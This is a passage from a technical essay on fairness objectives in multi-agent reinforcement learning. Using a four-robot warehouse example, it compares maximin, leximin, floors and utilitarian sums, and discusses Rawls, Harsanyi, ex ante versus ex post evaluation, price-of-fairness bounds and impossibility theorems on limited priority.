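With those values, robot 1 has a utility of −38 under policy A, because it is eight deliveries behind each of the other three, and a utility of 1 under policy D. So if robot 1 could bring about D by getting in everyone's way, it would be acting correctly by its own objective, even though it would make fewer deliveries. An agent at the bottom with $\alpha = 5$ gains utility by giving up one unit of its own return whenever this lowers each of the others' returns by more than 1.2 units. The guilt term has no comparable effect at 0.05, because an agent ahead of the others would reduce its penalty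 by at most 0.05 for each unit of return it gave up.

Hughes and colleagues gave each agent its own utility to maximize. If a designer instead maximized the sum of these utilities, the average-difference penalty would return with a weight of $(\alpha + \beta)/2$. Strong Pareto requires $\alpha + \beta$ to be less than 1, but here it is 5.05. The summed utility is −8.4 for policy A and 4 for policy D. Agents with such utilities may not level down in practice, and in the experiments the penalties helped groups cooperate and collect more. But the objective permits leveling down, and whether it happens depends on what an envious agent can do in its environment.

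A training objective that only minimizes inequality, the counterpart of Parfit's pure egalitarian, is worse still. It ranks B and D equally because neither has any inequality, although every robot makes twice as many deliveries under B. A policy under which no robot ever moves would tie for best.

Some designers use equality as a constraint and maximize the total among policies that treat everyone alike. This excludes A and leaves B, or D if B isn't available. Similar constraints are common in systems that make decisions about people. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) found cases where constraints meant to improve fairness made certain subgroups significantly worse off. This is a weaker finding than a loss for everyone, but it shows that calling something a fairness constraint guarantees very little about its effects.

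### Taking the minimum at every step

The two proofs apply to whatever numbers the rule takes as input. If those numbers are whole-episode returns, maximin can't favor a policy under which every agent collects less over the episode, but this isn't guaranteed for other inputs.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to maximize the sum of rewards given after each step. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that a welfare function of whole-episode returns doesn't break down into such rewards, because the best action depends on how much each party has already received. An obvious shortcut is to give the group the lowest of the agents' rewards at each step and let the algorithm add these up.

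Suppose two agents share a resource that only one can use at a time. If they take turns, the one using it gets 10 and the other gets 0, so each averages 5 per step, but the lower reward at every step is 0. A second policy gives both agents 1 at every step. Applying maximin at each step, instead of to total rewards, therefore ranks the second policy first, even though both agents end up with 10 instead of 50 over ten steps.

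Leximin fails in the same way if the designer applies it step by step. It ranks (1, 1) above (0, 10) because the lowest reward is 1 rather than 0, so the higher rewards are never compared. However often this comparison is repeated, it ignores the fact that the agents take turns. The strong Pareto proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows that leximin never wastes reward within a step, and the waste in this example is across steps.

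The shortcut can look safe, because the sum of the lowest rewards is never more than the lowest whole-episode return:

$$\sum_t \min_i r_i^t \;\le\; \min_i \sum_t r_i^t .$$

At each step, the lowest reward is no higher than agent $j$'s reward, for every $j$, and summing over the steps gives the inequality. A high value on the left-hand side therefore guarantees a high lowest return, but when the value is low, the lowest return may be high or low. The policy that maximizes the left-hand side may also do badly on the right-hand side.

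The shortcut would be close to useless in the warehouse. Robots get a reward only when they make a delivery, and four robots will rarely deliver at the same moment, so the lowest reward is 0 at almost every step, whether the policy is good or bad.

Hughes and colleagues ran into the same timing problem when they extended their formula from one-shot games to longer ones. They solved it by comparing running totals that fade over time. At each step, an agent's old total is multiplied by a number below 1, and its new reward is added. For the two agents who take turns, maximin then favors taking turns over a steady reward of 1 if that number is greater than 1/9, because after many steps even the lower of their two running totals is higher than the total from the steady reward. If the agents took turns of a hundred steps rather than one, the totals would have to fade much more slowly.

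How far back to look is partly a question about fairness. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. The assistant should remember who got their favorite last week. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) distinguishes methods that assess fairness at an intermediate or final state from methods that consider the entire history of allocations. There may be cases in which each step should count by itself. If the reward is food and a step is a month, an agent that gets nothing this month can't wait until a later month to eat. But then the return over the episode is the wrong measure of how well off the agent is, and the designer should openly replace that measure instead of keeping it and taking the minimum at each step.

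### Taking the minimum after the coin lands

Chance creates a similar problem. Suppose that instead of the two agents taking turns, a fair coin flip at the start of each episode decides which agent gets 10 at every step and which gets 0. Over ten steps, one agent gets 100 and the other gets 0, so before the flip each agent's expected total is 50.

As with the movie and the ballet, the score depends on whether the designer averages over episodes before taking the minimum, which gives the minimum of expectations, $\min_i \mathbb{E}[u_i]$, or afterwards, which gives the expected minimum, $\mathbb{E}[\min_i u_i]$. Here the difference is much larger:

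| Policy over ten steps | Sum of per-step minima | Expected minimum | Minimum of expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Coin decides who gets everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Both get 1 at every step | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column gives each agent's expected return. An algorithm that maximizes the expected minimum would therefore choose the steady policy over the coin, lowering both agents' expected returns from 50 to 10. It would make the same choice even if the steady policy yielded a total of 0.01. So would leximin if the designer applied it to each episode separately, because the lowest return in (10, 10) is higher than in either (100, 0) or (0, 100).

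This case still differs from the step-by-step case, in which both agents lose 40 for certain when they give up taking turns. When they give up the coin, both lose in expectation, but in every episode the agent that would have lost the toss gets 10 instead of nothing, so they are never both worse off in the same episode. Whether this second case is a failure depends on whether fairness should be judged before or after the coin is tossed.

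### Before or after chance

Economists call the two points of view *ex ante* and *ex post*, and the Pareto principle has a version for each (Mongin and Pivato 2018). The expected minimum violates the ex ante version, since maximizing it can mean choosing a policy under which everyone expects less. It satisfies the ex post version, because if every agent does worse in every possible outcome, the lowest return is lower in every outcome and so is its average.

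The issue doesn't arise with the utilitarian sum, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This advantage seems to be nearly unique. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that only utilitarian rules satisfy both Pareto optimality and a linearity condition, which he interprets in terms of the timing of the assessment. Anyone who wants to favor the worst-off therefore has to give up one of these two conditions.

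*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) illustrates the case for judging outcomes with an example. Two children will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second gives one child perfect sight (utility 1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each child is equally likely to get perfect sight. Each child's expected utility is therefore 0.825 with the second medicine, slightly higher than with the first.

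Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the first option. If she knew which child would be lucky, she would rightly prefer to help the other, whichever child that is. She therefore already knows what she would choose with all the facts, and they argue that it would be irrational not to choose it now. The same reasoning applies to real policies. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected costs slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object to treating that judgment as decisive, because screening would have helped some of the women who would end up worst off.

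Their argument supports the expected minimum only up to a point. It begins with a judgment about known outcomes, that 0.8 for both children is better than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. Choosing the equal outcome gives the worse-off child 0.15 more and the better-off child 0.2 less. They explicitly don't assume that any gain for the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss for others. In the coin example, the steady policy gives the loser 10 and takes 90 from the winner, and someone may well think that loss is too large for the gain, even when they know who the winner is. The argument gives such a person no reason to abandon the coin. So part of what looks bad about the expected minimum comes from the extreme priority that maximin gives the worst-off even when outcomes are known.

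The best-known argument for the ex ante view comes from the economist Peter Diamond. A single prize can go either directly to Ann or to the winner of a coin toss between Ann and Bob. Either way, one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0, so the expected minimum is the same, but tossing the coin seems fairer. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) replies that if a fair chance matters, those numbers are incomplete, because having had a chance must itself affect how good the result is. This reply could work for people, but it is harder to apply to agents whose returns are just the rewards a programmer defined, unless the programmer adds a reward for having had a chance.

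Fleurbaey also has an example against the ex ante view. Suppose climate change will either benefit the far north and south and ruin the tropics, or do the reverse, and the final distribution will be terrible in both cases. If the chances are such that nobody's expected well-being falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless while knowing that it will end badly. Fleurbaey recommends a class of criteria that first find, for each outcome, the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then take the expected value of that level. The expected minimum belongs to this class, because maximin counts an outcome as exactly as good as one in which everyone has the well-being of its worst-off person. It therefore avoids a defect he finds in some other ex post criteria, which overrule people's attitudes to risk even when everyone will share the same fate.

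For learning agents, it matters whether the same agents play repeated episodes. If the same two agents play a thousand episodes with a new coin toss each time, each will collect close to 50 per episode, because the large differences within episodes will mostly cancel out. The minimum of expectations is then close to what each agent actually receives per episode, and replacing the coin with the steady policy would reduce both agents' returns by about four fifths. If there is only one episode, or different agents take part each time, no agent actually receives the average over episodes.

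Some published algorithms apply the welfare function to expected returns, and others maximize expected welfare. The weak Pareto proof applies directly to the objective of Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, which takes expectations first. Siddique and colleagues also take expectations first. They say that maximizing expected welfare can't ensure fairness because the welfare function isn't linear, but nonlinearity shows only that the two forms differ. Fan and colleagues maximize expected welfare for an equally good reason, which is to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode.

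Their example uses the Nash welfare function, the geometric mean of the users' returns. One policy picks one of two users at random to get a return of 1 and gives the other 0, while another gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The second policy has a higher expected Nash welfare, although both users expect slightly less from it. So welfare functions other than maximin that favor equality can also recommend a lower expected return for everyone when the designer applies them to the returns users actually receive rather than to their expected returns.

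The ex post form is also harder to optimize. Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare in general, whereas the best policy for the Nash welfare of expected returns can be computed efficiently. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) compare the two forms in a problem where a decision-maker divides a fixed budget among $n$ agents who arrive one at a time, and learns how much each would benefit only when that agent arrives. The benchmark is what someone who could see the future would achieve. For the minimum of expectations, the decision-maker can always secure at least half of the benchmark if the probabilities are known. For alpha-fair welfare judged after the fact, with any alpha above 1, the best possible guarantee is $1/n$ of the benchmark, which splitting the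 budget equally achieves.

An objective can also fall between the two forms. The one in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* averages over starting states last. If the coin toss is part of the starting state, the objective is applied to a return of 100 for one agent and 0 for the other, and the steady policy scores higher. If the toss happens during the first step, the objective is applied to an expected return of 50 for each agent, and the coin policy scores higher. Moving the toss therefore reverses the ranking of the two policies without changing what the agents receive, already when alpha equals 1 and the objective adds up the logarithms of the expected returns.

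## How much can one agent cost the rest of the group?

When applied to expected returns, maximin and leximin can favor a loss for every agent except one, but not a loss for every agent. How much the others lose depends on whether the group can help its worst-off member and, if it can, how much they must give up for a given gain to that member.

### When nobody can help the worst-off agent

With robot 1 stuck at two deliveries, maximin counts the other robots' returns only up to 2, so A and B tie. If robot 1's motor fails and its return is stuck at 0, the others' returns don't count at all. Every policy then has a minimum of 0, including one under which no robot moves, so a learning algorithm can't raise the minimum by changing the policy.

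Leximin handles this case well because it ranks the policies as if the stuck agent weren't there. If an agent has the same return in two profiles, deleting that return from both sorted lists doesn't change which list is higher at the first position where they differ. The next agent up is then treated as the worst-off.

But helping that agent may mean large losses for the others. Suppose a fifth robot with a dead motor joins the other four, so that policy A gives (0, 2, 10, 10, 10) and policy C gives (0, 2.1, 3, 3, 3). Maximin ranks the two equally because the dead robot gets 0 under both. Leximin ranks C higher because robot 1, the next worst off, does better under C. In this group, a designer who switches from maximin to leximin to avoid waste commits the other three robots to losing 21 deliveries in total so that robot 1 can gain a tenth of a delivery.

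### When the group can hardly help

The exchange rate of 210 to one between A and C can get worse if the gain shrinks or the group grows. If robot 1 rises only to 2.001, the rate is 21,000 to one. If 999 other robots each lose seven deliveries so that robot 1 can gain a tenth of one, the rate is 69,930 to one. Both rules allow any rate, however high, as long as every other robot stays above 2, robot 1's old level.

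Leximin's treatment of the other agents also changes abruptly once the worst-off agent can gain anything at all. Leximin ranks (2, 10, 10, 10) above (2, 3, 3, 3), but it ranks (2.000001, 3, 3, 3) above both. So the three faster robots keep their 10 deliveries each if robot 1 is stuck at 2, but they drop to 3 each if that gains robot 1 a millionth of a delivery. A designer who estimates returns from a limited number of episodes can't tell these two situations apart.

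### The objection in Rawls, Arrow, Harsanyi and Sen

Rawls himself raised a version of this objection. It seems extraordinary, he wrote, that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He compared this to a known problem with using maximin to choose under uncertainty. One option pays 0 or $n$, depending on the circumstances, and the other pays $1/n$ or 1. Maximin selects the second option for every $n$ above zero, because $1/n$ is more than 0. That may be sensible when $n$ is small, but it becomes irrational at some point. If the two payoffs go to two agents instead, then at $n = 1{,}000$ one agent gives up 999 so that the other can gain a thousandth.

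The economist Arrow (1973) pointed out in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* that there can easily be medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and are so expensive that they reduce the rest of the population to poverty. Maximin would apparently require a society to adopt them.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) describes a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients critically ill with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer, and the drug would prolong his life by several months. Harsanyi says the doctor should treat the cancer patient under the difference principle, because he is the less fortunate of the two, but should treat the otherwise healthy patient according to utilitarianism and common sense.

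This case is weaker than it looks. Maximin compares the worst-off position in each possible outcome, regardless of who was worst off beforehand. Whichever patient goes without the drug presumably dies soon. If the measure is the life each patient has left, the minimum is therefore close to zero either way, and leximin gives the drug to the patient who can recover. Harsanyi's verdict depends on a different measure, such as one on which the cancer patient's whole life is the worse of the two whoever gets the drug.

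His second case avoids the difficulty. Two people have all they need materially, and society has a surplus that it can't divide. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and an all-consuming interest in the subject, or it can give remedial training to someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. The second person is worse off either way, so the difference principle assigns him the surplus. Harsanyi then extends the case to a large society, where an extremely expensive treatment would very slightly improve the condition of one person with such a disability. The society could fund it only by denying some of its most brilliant members a higher education. The principle requires the treatment no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

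Amartya Sen worried about how many people one person can override. Someone who accepts that the worse-off party should win a conflict between two people will find it hard to resist letting one person's small gain override the interests of a million others, even if they hesitate to go that far. From policy A, robot 1 can gain 0.03 while robot 2 falls from 10 to 3, then another 0.03 at robot 3's expense, and finally 0.04 at robot 4's expense. The worse-off robot wins each of these two-robot conflicts, and the three steps lead from A to C. With smaller gains, the same procedure works for a million robots.

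Rawls thought that giving priority to whoever would benefit more treats the worse-off person as a mere means, which Kant prohibited. Harsanyi replied that using someone as a means involves using their body or abilities, and that refusing them a resource they never owned does neither. He added that if the phrase did cover such refusals, it would count more strongly against sacrificing a great need to a trivial one. The warehouse example supports Harsanyi's reply, because three robots spend most of their time clearing the way for the fourth under policy C, while no robot works for another under policy A.

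### "A macro not a micro principle"

In a 1974 reply, which Harsanyi quotes, Rawls said that maximin was never meant for small-scale situations such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" because a country faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, which affects several hundred thousand people. He also asked what number of people could mark the boundary between two sets of basic moral principles.

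The reply is stronger than Harsanyi allows if the restriction concerns the kind of decision rather than the number of people. Rawls applied his principle to the basic structure of society because its effects are profound and begin at birth, whereas people enter most other positions voluntarily. A training objective resembles a basic structure in that the designer fixes it before the agents learn anything and it shapes everything they do. But the resulting joint policy divides aisles and shelves among four particular robots, which is much closer to the doctor's decision. If Rawls's restriction is sound, the examples do not count against his theory, but the designer should not use maximin here.

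Rawls answered that choices like the billion-dollar case don't arise in a society that also has equal liberties and open positions, as his theory requires. In such a society, he argued, better prospects for the better-off cover the costs of training and encourage better work, and so keep improving the position of the worst-off, "up to a certain point anyway." Arrow thought this clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and income tax for the rich at the same time. He also pointed out that if everyone's satisfaction does rise together, maximin and the utilitarian sum recommend the same policies, so it no longer matters which is right.

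Rawls's stated assumptions are weaker than they appear in Arrow's summary, and they don't exclude costly agents. His assumption that positions are close-knit excludes stuck agents, but A and C satisfy it because all four robots' returns differ between A and C. He also assumed that positions are chain-connected, meaning that any advantage that raises the lowest position also raises those in between. This doesn't apply to a move from C to A, which lowers the lowest position. Rawls also said that his principle didn't depend on either assumption, and that where they fail, the better-off should have no veto over benefits for the least favored.

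The remaining claim, that severe conflicts are rare in a just society, is factual, and the designer can check the corresponding claim for a group of agents. If four robots carry one heavy shelf together and split the reward, their returns rise and fall together, and all three rules select the same policy, unlike in the warehouse example.

### Who counts as worst off?

Rawls intended the "least advantaged" to be a group, not a single person. He suggested including everyone with no more than the average income and wealth of unskilled workers, or everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, and then averaging over that group. He admitted that the choice was somewhat ad hoc.

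Maximizing the average of the least advantaged group prevents a small gain for its worst-off member from justifying a larger total loss to its other members. Suppose that of a hundred robots, eighty make 10 deliveries, nineteen make 4 and one makes 1.9, and that the slowest twenty are the least advantaged group. A policy that raises the slowest robot to 2 and lowers the other nineteen in the group to 3 improves the minimum, but it reduces the group's average from about 3.9 to 2.95, so a designer who maximizes that average would reject it. However, the designer would accept a policy that gives each of the twenty an extra hundredth of a delivery and takes five from each of the other eighty, although the group gains only 0.2 deliveries in total and the rest lose 400. Robots outside the group have no more protection than they had under maximin. In the original example, robot 1 is a group of one,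 so averaging makes no difference.

So a lot depends on where the line is drawn. *Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2006) studies which ways of drawing it allow real trade-offs among the badly off. One way is to set a fixed cutoff, such as the minimum for a decent life. A designer could then add up the returns, counting each only up to the cutoff, and break ties by the ordinary total. With a cutoff of 5, policy A scores 17 and policy C scores 11.1, so A wins. With a cutoff of 3, A scores 11 and C still scores 11.1, so C wins again.

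Most people, however, think of the least advantaged in relative terms, which leaves fewer options. One is to count agents as least advantaged if their return is below some fraction of the average. This cutoff never falls when every agent gains, it excludes the best-off agents whenever returns are unequal, and it includes everyone else if the best-off are far enough ahead. Tungodden and Vallentyne add a weak form of priority, under which a change is an improvement if it benefits some of the least advantaged and harms none of them, whatever it does to the rest. They prove that under these conditions, if rankings contain no cycles, a profile with a lower minimum can never rank above one with a higher minimum. Policy A therefore can't rank above policy C, even though the principle was supposed to apply to a whole group.

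The priority principle leaves more room for trade-offs if the cutoff for the least advantaged is above the lowest return and depends only on that return. Suppose it is twice the lowest return. Under C the cutoff is then 4.2, so all four robots are among the least advantaged. Three of them lose in the move from A to C, so the principle no longer requires C. But if C gave those three robots 4.3 deliveries each instead of 3, they would not be among the least advantaged under either policy, and the principle would require C. They would lose 17.1 deliveries in total so that robot 1 could gain a tenth of a delivery. This cutoff limits how low the others' returns can fall, but not how much they can lose for each delivery robot 1 gains.

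### Reciprocity

Late in his career, Rawls defended the difference principle as an expression of reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, reconstructs the argument, which starts from an equal division of income under very high taxes. As taxes fall, everybody gains until the less advantaged are doing as well as they can. Any further cut helps the better-off at the expense of the less advantaged, and Rawls thought the better-off would show reciprocity by agreeing to stop the cuts there.

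Otsuka objects that this stopping point comes first only because we start at the high-tax end, and that nothing justifies moving in that direction or in small steps. Everyone would also gain from moving directly from the equal division to the policy that maximizes average income while keeping everyone above a social minimum. Moving from there to Rawls's preferred point would harm the better-off.

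Suppose the four robots start from equality at policy D, where each makes one delivery. All four gain if the group moves to either C, (2.1, 3, 3, 3), or A, (2, 10, 10, 10). But moving from C to A makes robot 1 worse off, and moving from A to C makes the other three worse off, so mutual benefit relative to equality doesn't decide between A and C.

Otsuka still accepts the difference principle. He defends it with a more personal idea of reciprocity. On this idea, it matters whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been, and society can justify the principle to each of them. Warehouse robots are not owed a justification, but the idea could apply if each robot worked for a different shopkeeper. Under policy A, the shopkeeper with robot 1 could complain that she might have had another tenth of a delivery. Under policy C, each of the other three could complain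 of a loss seventy times as large. A defense like this has to explain why her complaint should take priority over theirs. The reason is presumably that she is also the worst off.

### A floor for every agent

Maximizing the average subject to a minimum, the alternative that Otsuka takes from Rawls, still ensures that no agent falls below some level, which is probably what many designers want from maximin. In the warehouse, the highest level that the group can guarantee to all four robots is 2.1, and finding that number is a maximin problem. A designer who knows it can decide how high to set the floor. A floor of 2 permits policy A. If the group can choose between policies at random before each episode, a floor of 2.05 leads it to follow A half the time and C half the time, with expected returns of (2.05, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5). The other three robots still lose a total of 210 deliveries for each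 delivery the worst-off robot gains, but the designer has chosen to raise that robot's return by a twentieth of a delivery rather than a tenth.

One of Rawls's arguments seems to support a floor better than it supports maximin. He thought people choosing principles for their society would want to secure a satisfactory minimum and would have little reason to risk it for something better. But if the minimum is already satisfactory, they also have little reason to give up a great deal to raise it slightly.

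A floor makes most sense when a particular level of return matters in practice, such as the number of deliveries a robot must make to fulfill a contract. If an agent cannot reach the floor, no policy satisfies the constraint, and the designer has to exempt that agent or lower the floor. Maximin has one practical advantage over the sum, which is that it requires less detailed comparisons between people. Harsanyi conceded this advantage for studies of taxation and income distribution.

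### How large can the total loss be?

The exchange rate between two agents has no upper limit, but under certain assumptions the group's total loss does. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) defines the price of a fair rule as the fraction of the highest achievable total that the group gives up by following it. Its "max-min fairness" is leximin applied after dividing each agent's return by the highest return that agent could achieve. The paper compares this rule with proportional fairness, which maximizes the product of the returns.

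Their main theorem assumes that returns are never negative and that every agent has the same highest achievable return. It also assumes that the set of achievable profiles is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that any weighted average of two achievable profiles is achievable too. For $n$ agents, the losses are then at most

$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \;\text{ (max-min)}, \qquad 1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \;\text{ (proportional)}.$$

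| Number of agents | Largest loss, max-min | Bound on loss, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81% |

To prove the bound for max-min, scale returns so that each agent's maximum is 1, and let $\varphi$ be the highest level that all agents can reach together. Max-min fairness gives every agent at least $\varphi$, so the total is at least $n\varphi$. Because the set of achievable profiles is convex, there are non-negative agent weights, summing to 1, for which no achievable profile has a weighted sum above $\varphi$. No weight exceeds $\varphi$, since each agent can reach 1. In any achievable profile, the agents' shortfalls from 1 therefore have a weighted sum of at least $1-\varphi$ and an unweighted sum of at least $(1-\varphi)/\varphi$. So no total exceeds $n + 1 - 1/\varphi$. The ratio of $n\varphi$ to this upper bound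 is smallest at $\varphi = 2/(n+1)$, where it equals $4n/(n+1)^2$.

A group of ten can lose this much. Suppose ten agents share one unit of a resource and none can get a return above 1. Five agents need a tenth of a unit for each unit of return, and the other five need a whole unit. The highest total return is 5.5, because the efficient agents get 1 each and the remaining half unit of resource yields another 0.5. Max-min fairness gives all ten agents about 0.18, for a total of about 1.8, which is two thirds lower. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) shows that the proportional bound is exact only when the number of agents is a perfect square, so the bound for ten agents is slightly too high. The paper also lowers the figure for two agents from 8.6 to 6.7 percent.

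Going from A to C reduces the four robots' total deliveries by 65 percent, which exceeds the max-min bound of 36 percent for four agents. This is possible because the bound assumes that every agent could reach the same highest return if the whole group worked for it, whereas robot 1 can reach at most 2.1 and the others can reach 10. That assumption excludes the agents that would most reduce the group's total.

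Dividing by each agent's own maximum, as Bertsimas and colleagues do, greatly changes the result. Under A, robot 1 is at 95 percent of its maximum and the others are at 100 percent. Under C, robot 1 is at 100 percent and the others are at 30 percent. If the group can mix the two policies, this version of max-min fairness selects C in only about 6 percent of episodes and lowers the total by about 4 percent. A stuck agent is always at 100 percent, so it doesn't lower the total. The drawback is that a robot with a bad wheel no longer counts as badly off, even though a designer may have chosen a fairness objective to help such a robot.

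This scaling doesn't guarantee a small loss, either. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that when agents' maximum returns differ, the worst-case loss is greatest if one agent can achieve a lot and all the others very little. For large groups, that loss approaches the entire total under both fairness rules.

The bounds depend just as much on the set of possible returns being convex. Bertsimas and colleagues describe two players who can either give all the resources to one of them, for returns of 1 and 0, or split them and get a tiny return each. Max-min fairness selects the split, which loses almost all of the total return even with only two players. If the players can toss a coin for the resources and the designer looks at expected returns, each player expects 0.5 and the expected total is still 1. If the designer takes the minimum after the coin lands, that minimum is always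 0, so the coin toss doesn't help and the bounds no longer apply.

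## Can the worst-off agent have strong but limited priority?

Maximin and leximin put even the smallest gain for robot 1 ahead of very large losses to the other robots. Under the utilitarian sum, a thousandth of a delivery for each fast robot can outweigh the loss of everything robot 1 has, if there are enough fast robots. Many designers would want a rule between these extremes that puts the worst-off agent first when it has a lot to gain and each of the others has little to lose, and puts the others first when the amounts are reversed.

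It is hard to find a rule that gives the worst-off agent strong but limited priority. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) showed that anyone who thinks tiny gains to well-off people, however many, can't justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off has to accept maximin if they also think that duplicating everyone shouldn't change a ranking.

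### The conditions

In this debate, aggregating means adding up gains and losses across individuals. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2023) quotes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which aggregation seems wrong. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many millions are watching. But if we never aggregate, we are back to choosing policy C, which sacrifices the three fast robots.

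The theorem's conditions require a little aggregation and a little protection against it. In the statements below, adapted from Sakamoto's, $u$ is the profile before a change and $v$ is the profile after it.

- **Minimal aggregation:** a tiny loss to one agent can be outweighed by large gains to all the others. Formally, there is a group size $n$ such that, for every profile $u$ of $n$ agents and every agent $i$, there are amounts $\gamma > \delta > 0$ for which $v$ is at least as good as $u$ whenever $v_i \ge u_i - \delta$ and $v_j \ge u_j + \gamma$ for all $j \ne i$.
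- **Minimal non-aggregation:** a large gain to the worst-off agent outweighs small enough losses to the best-off, however many they are. Formally, there are levels $q < r$ and amounts $\alpha > \beta > 0$, the same for groups of every size, such that $v$ is at least as good as $u$ whenever an agent with the lowest return in $u$ gains at least $\alpha$ and ends no higher than $q$, the best-off agents each lose at most $\beta$ and remain best-off with at least $r$, and no other return changes.
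- **Replication invariance:** copying every agent the same number of times doesn't change the ranking. If $k * u$ is the profile with $k$ copies of each agent in $u$, then $u$ is at least as good as $v$ exactly when $k * u$ is at least as good as $k * v$.
- **Pigou-Dalton transfer:** moving some return from a better-off agent to a worse-off one doesn't make things worse, as long as the two don't change places. Formally, if $v_i = u_i - \varepsilon \ge v_j = u_j + \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$ and all other returns stay the same, then $v$ is at least as good as $u$.

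The fifth condition is weak Pareto, and the ranking must also be transitive. No ranking satisfies all of these conditions together.

### A proof with forty robots

Suppose non-aggregation holds with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $q = 5$ and $r = 9$. Then a gain of 2 deliveries for a worst-off robot that stays at or below 5 outweighs a loss of 1 for each of the best-off robots, if they stay at or above 9. Suppose also that, by aggregation, (1, 12, 12, 12) is at least as good as (2, 10, 10, 10), because the worst-off robot loses one delivery and each of the others gains two.

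With ten copies of each robot, there are ten slow robots and thirty fast ones. In the table, each profile is at least as good as the one above it.

| Profile | Slow robots (10) | Fast robots (30) | Condition used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of (2, 10, 10, 10) | 2 each | 10 each | |
| Ten copies of (1, 12, 12, 12) | 1 each | 12 each | Aggregation, replication invariance |
| One slow robot gains 2 | one at 3, nine at 1 | 11 each | Non-aggregation |
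| The slow robots share the gain | 1.2 each | 11 each | Pigou-Dalton |
| The last two steps again | 1.4 each | 10 each | Both |
| And once more | 1.6 each | 9 each | Both |

By transitivity, the last profile is at least as good as the first. But every robot is worse off in the last profile, since the slow robots have 1.6 instead of 2 and the fast robots have 9 instead of 10. Weak Pareto therefore ranks the last profile below the first, so the conditions contradict one another.

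Other numbers only change the length of the proof. The fast robots have to lose $\beta$ enough times to cancel their gain of $\gamma$, which takes three rounds here. There must also be enough slow robots that, when the gains are spread among them, none recovers its loss of $\delta$. The slow robots gain 6 deliveries in total over three rounds, so seven copies would have been enough. If aggregation applied only to much smaller losses and much larger gains, the proof would need more rounds and copies.

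Sakamoto also proves that a limited priority for worse-off agents can lead to leximin. Suppose that for every gain to one agent, however small, there is some smaller loss that the gain outweighs, no matter how many agents bear that loss, as long as they remain better off than the agent who gains. If the ranking also satisfies replication invariance and strong Pareto and treats all agents alike, it must be leximin, at least for comparisons between groups of the same size. The reason is again that the group can be copied. With $k$ copies, each slow agent has to gain only once, but every fast agent loses $k$ times, so the fast agents' losses have no upper limit. A designer who starts with Scanlon's modest thought about Jones can therefore end up with the absolute priority that made policy C look unreasonable.

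### A version without transfers

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* (2009), prove a version that needs neither the transfer condition nor weak Pareto. In their example, 100 people are at 0 and 400 are at 200. In each step, a different poor person gains 3 and every rich person loses 1, which counts as an improvement under non-aggregation. After 100 steps, the poor are at 3 and the rich are at 100, and the total has fallen from 80,000 to 40,300.

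The first profile is 100 copies of (0, 200, 200, 200, 200), and the last is 100 copies of (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). Aggregation favors (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) over (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), because one person has 3 less and four people have 100 more each. By replication invariance, the first profile in the chain is then better than the last, although each step was an improvement.

This shorter proof works only if the gain in each step is small enough that giving it up counts as a tiny loss. The 2010 form of non-aggregation doesn't guarantee this, since it covers only gains of at least $\alpha$, which may be larger than any loss that aggregation allows. That is why the forty robots had to share each gain. Fleurbaey and colleagues instead extend non-aggregation to every gain, however small, and let the acceptable loss depend on the size of the gain. They also require that the changes make things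 better, not just no worse. This lets them drop weak Pareto and replace transitivity with acyclicity, the rule that a chain of improvements never ends at something worse than its starting point.

| Version | Gains with priority | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fleurbaey and Tungodden | Above a minimum size | Replication invariance, transitivity, weak Pareto, Pigou-Dalton |
| With Vallentyne, no transfers | Any size | Replication invariance, acyclicity |
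| With Vallentyne, large gains only | Above a minimum size | Replication invariance, acyclicity, Pigou-Dalton |

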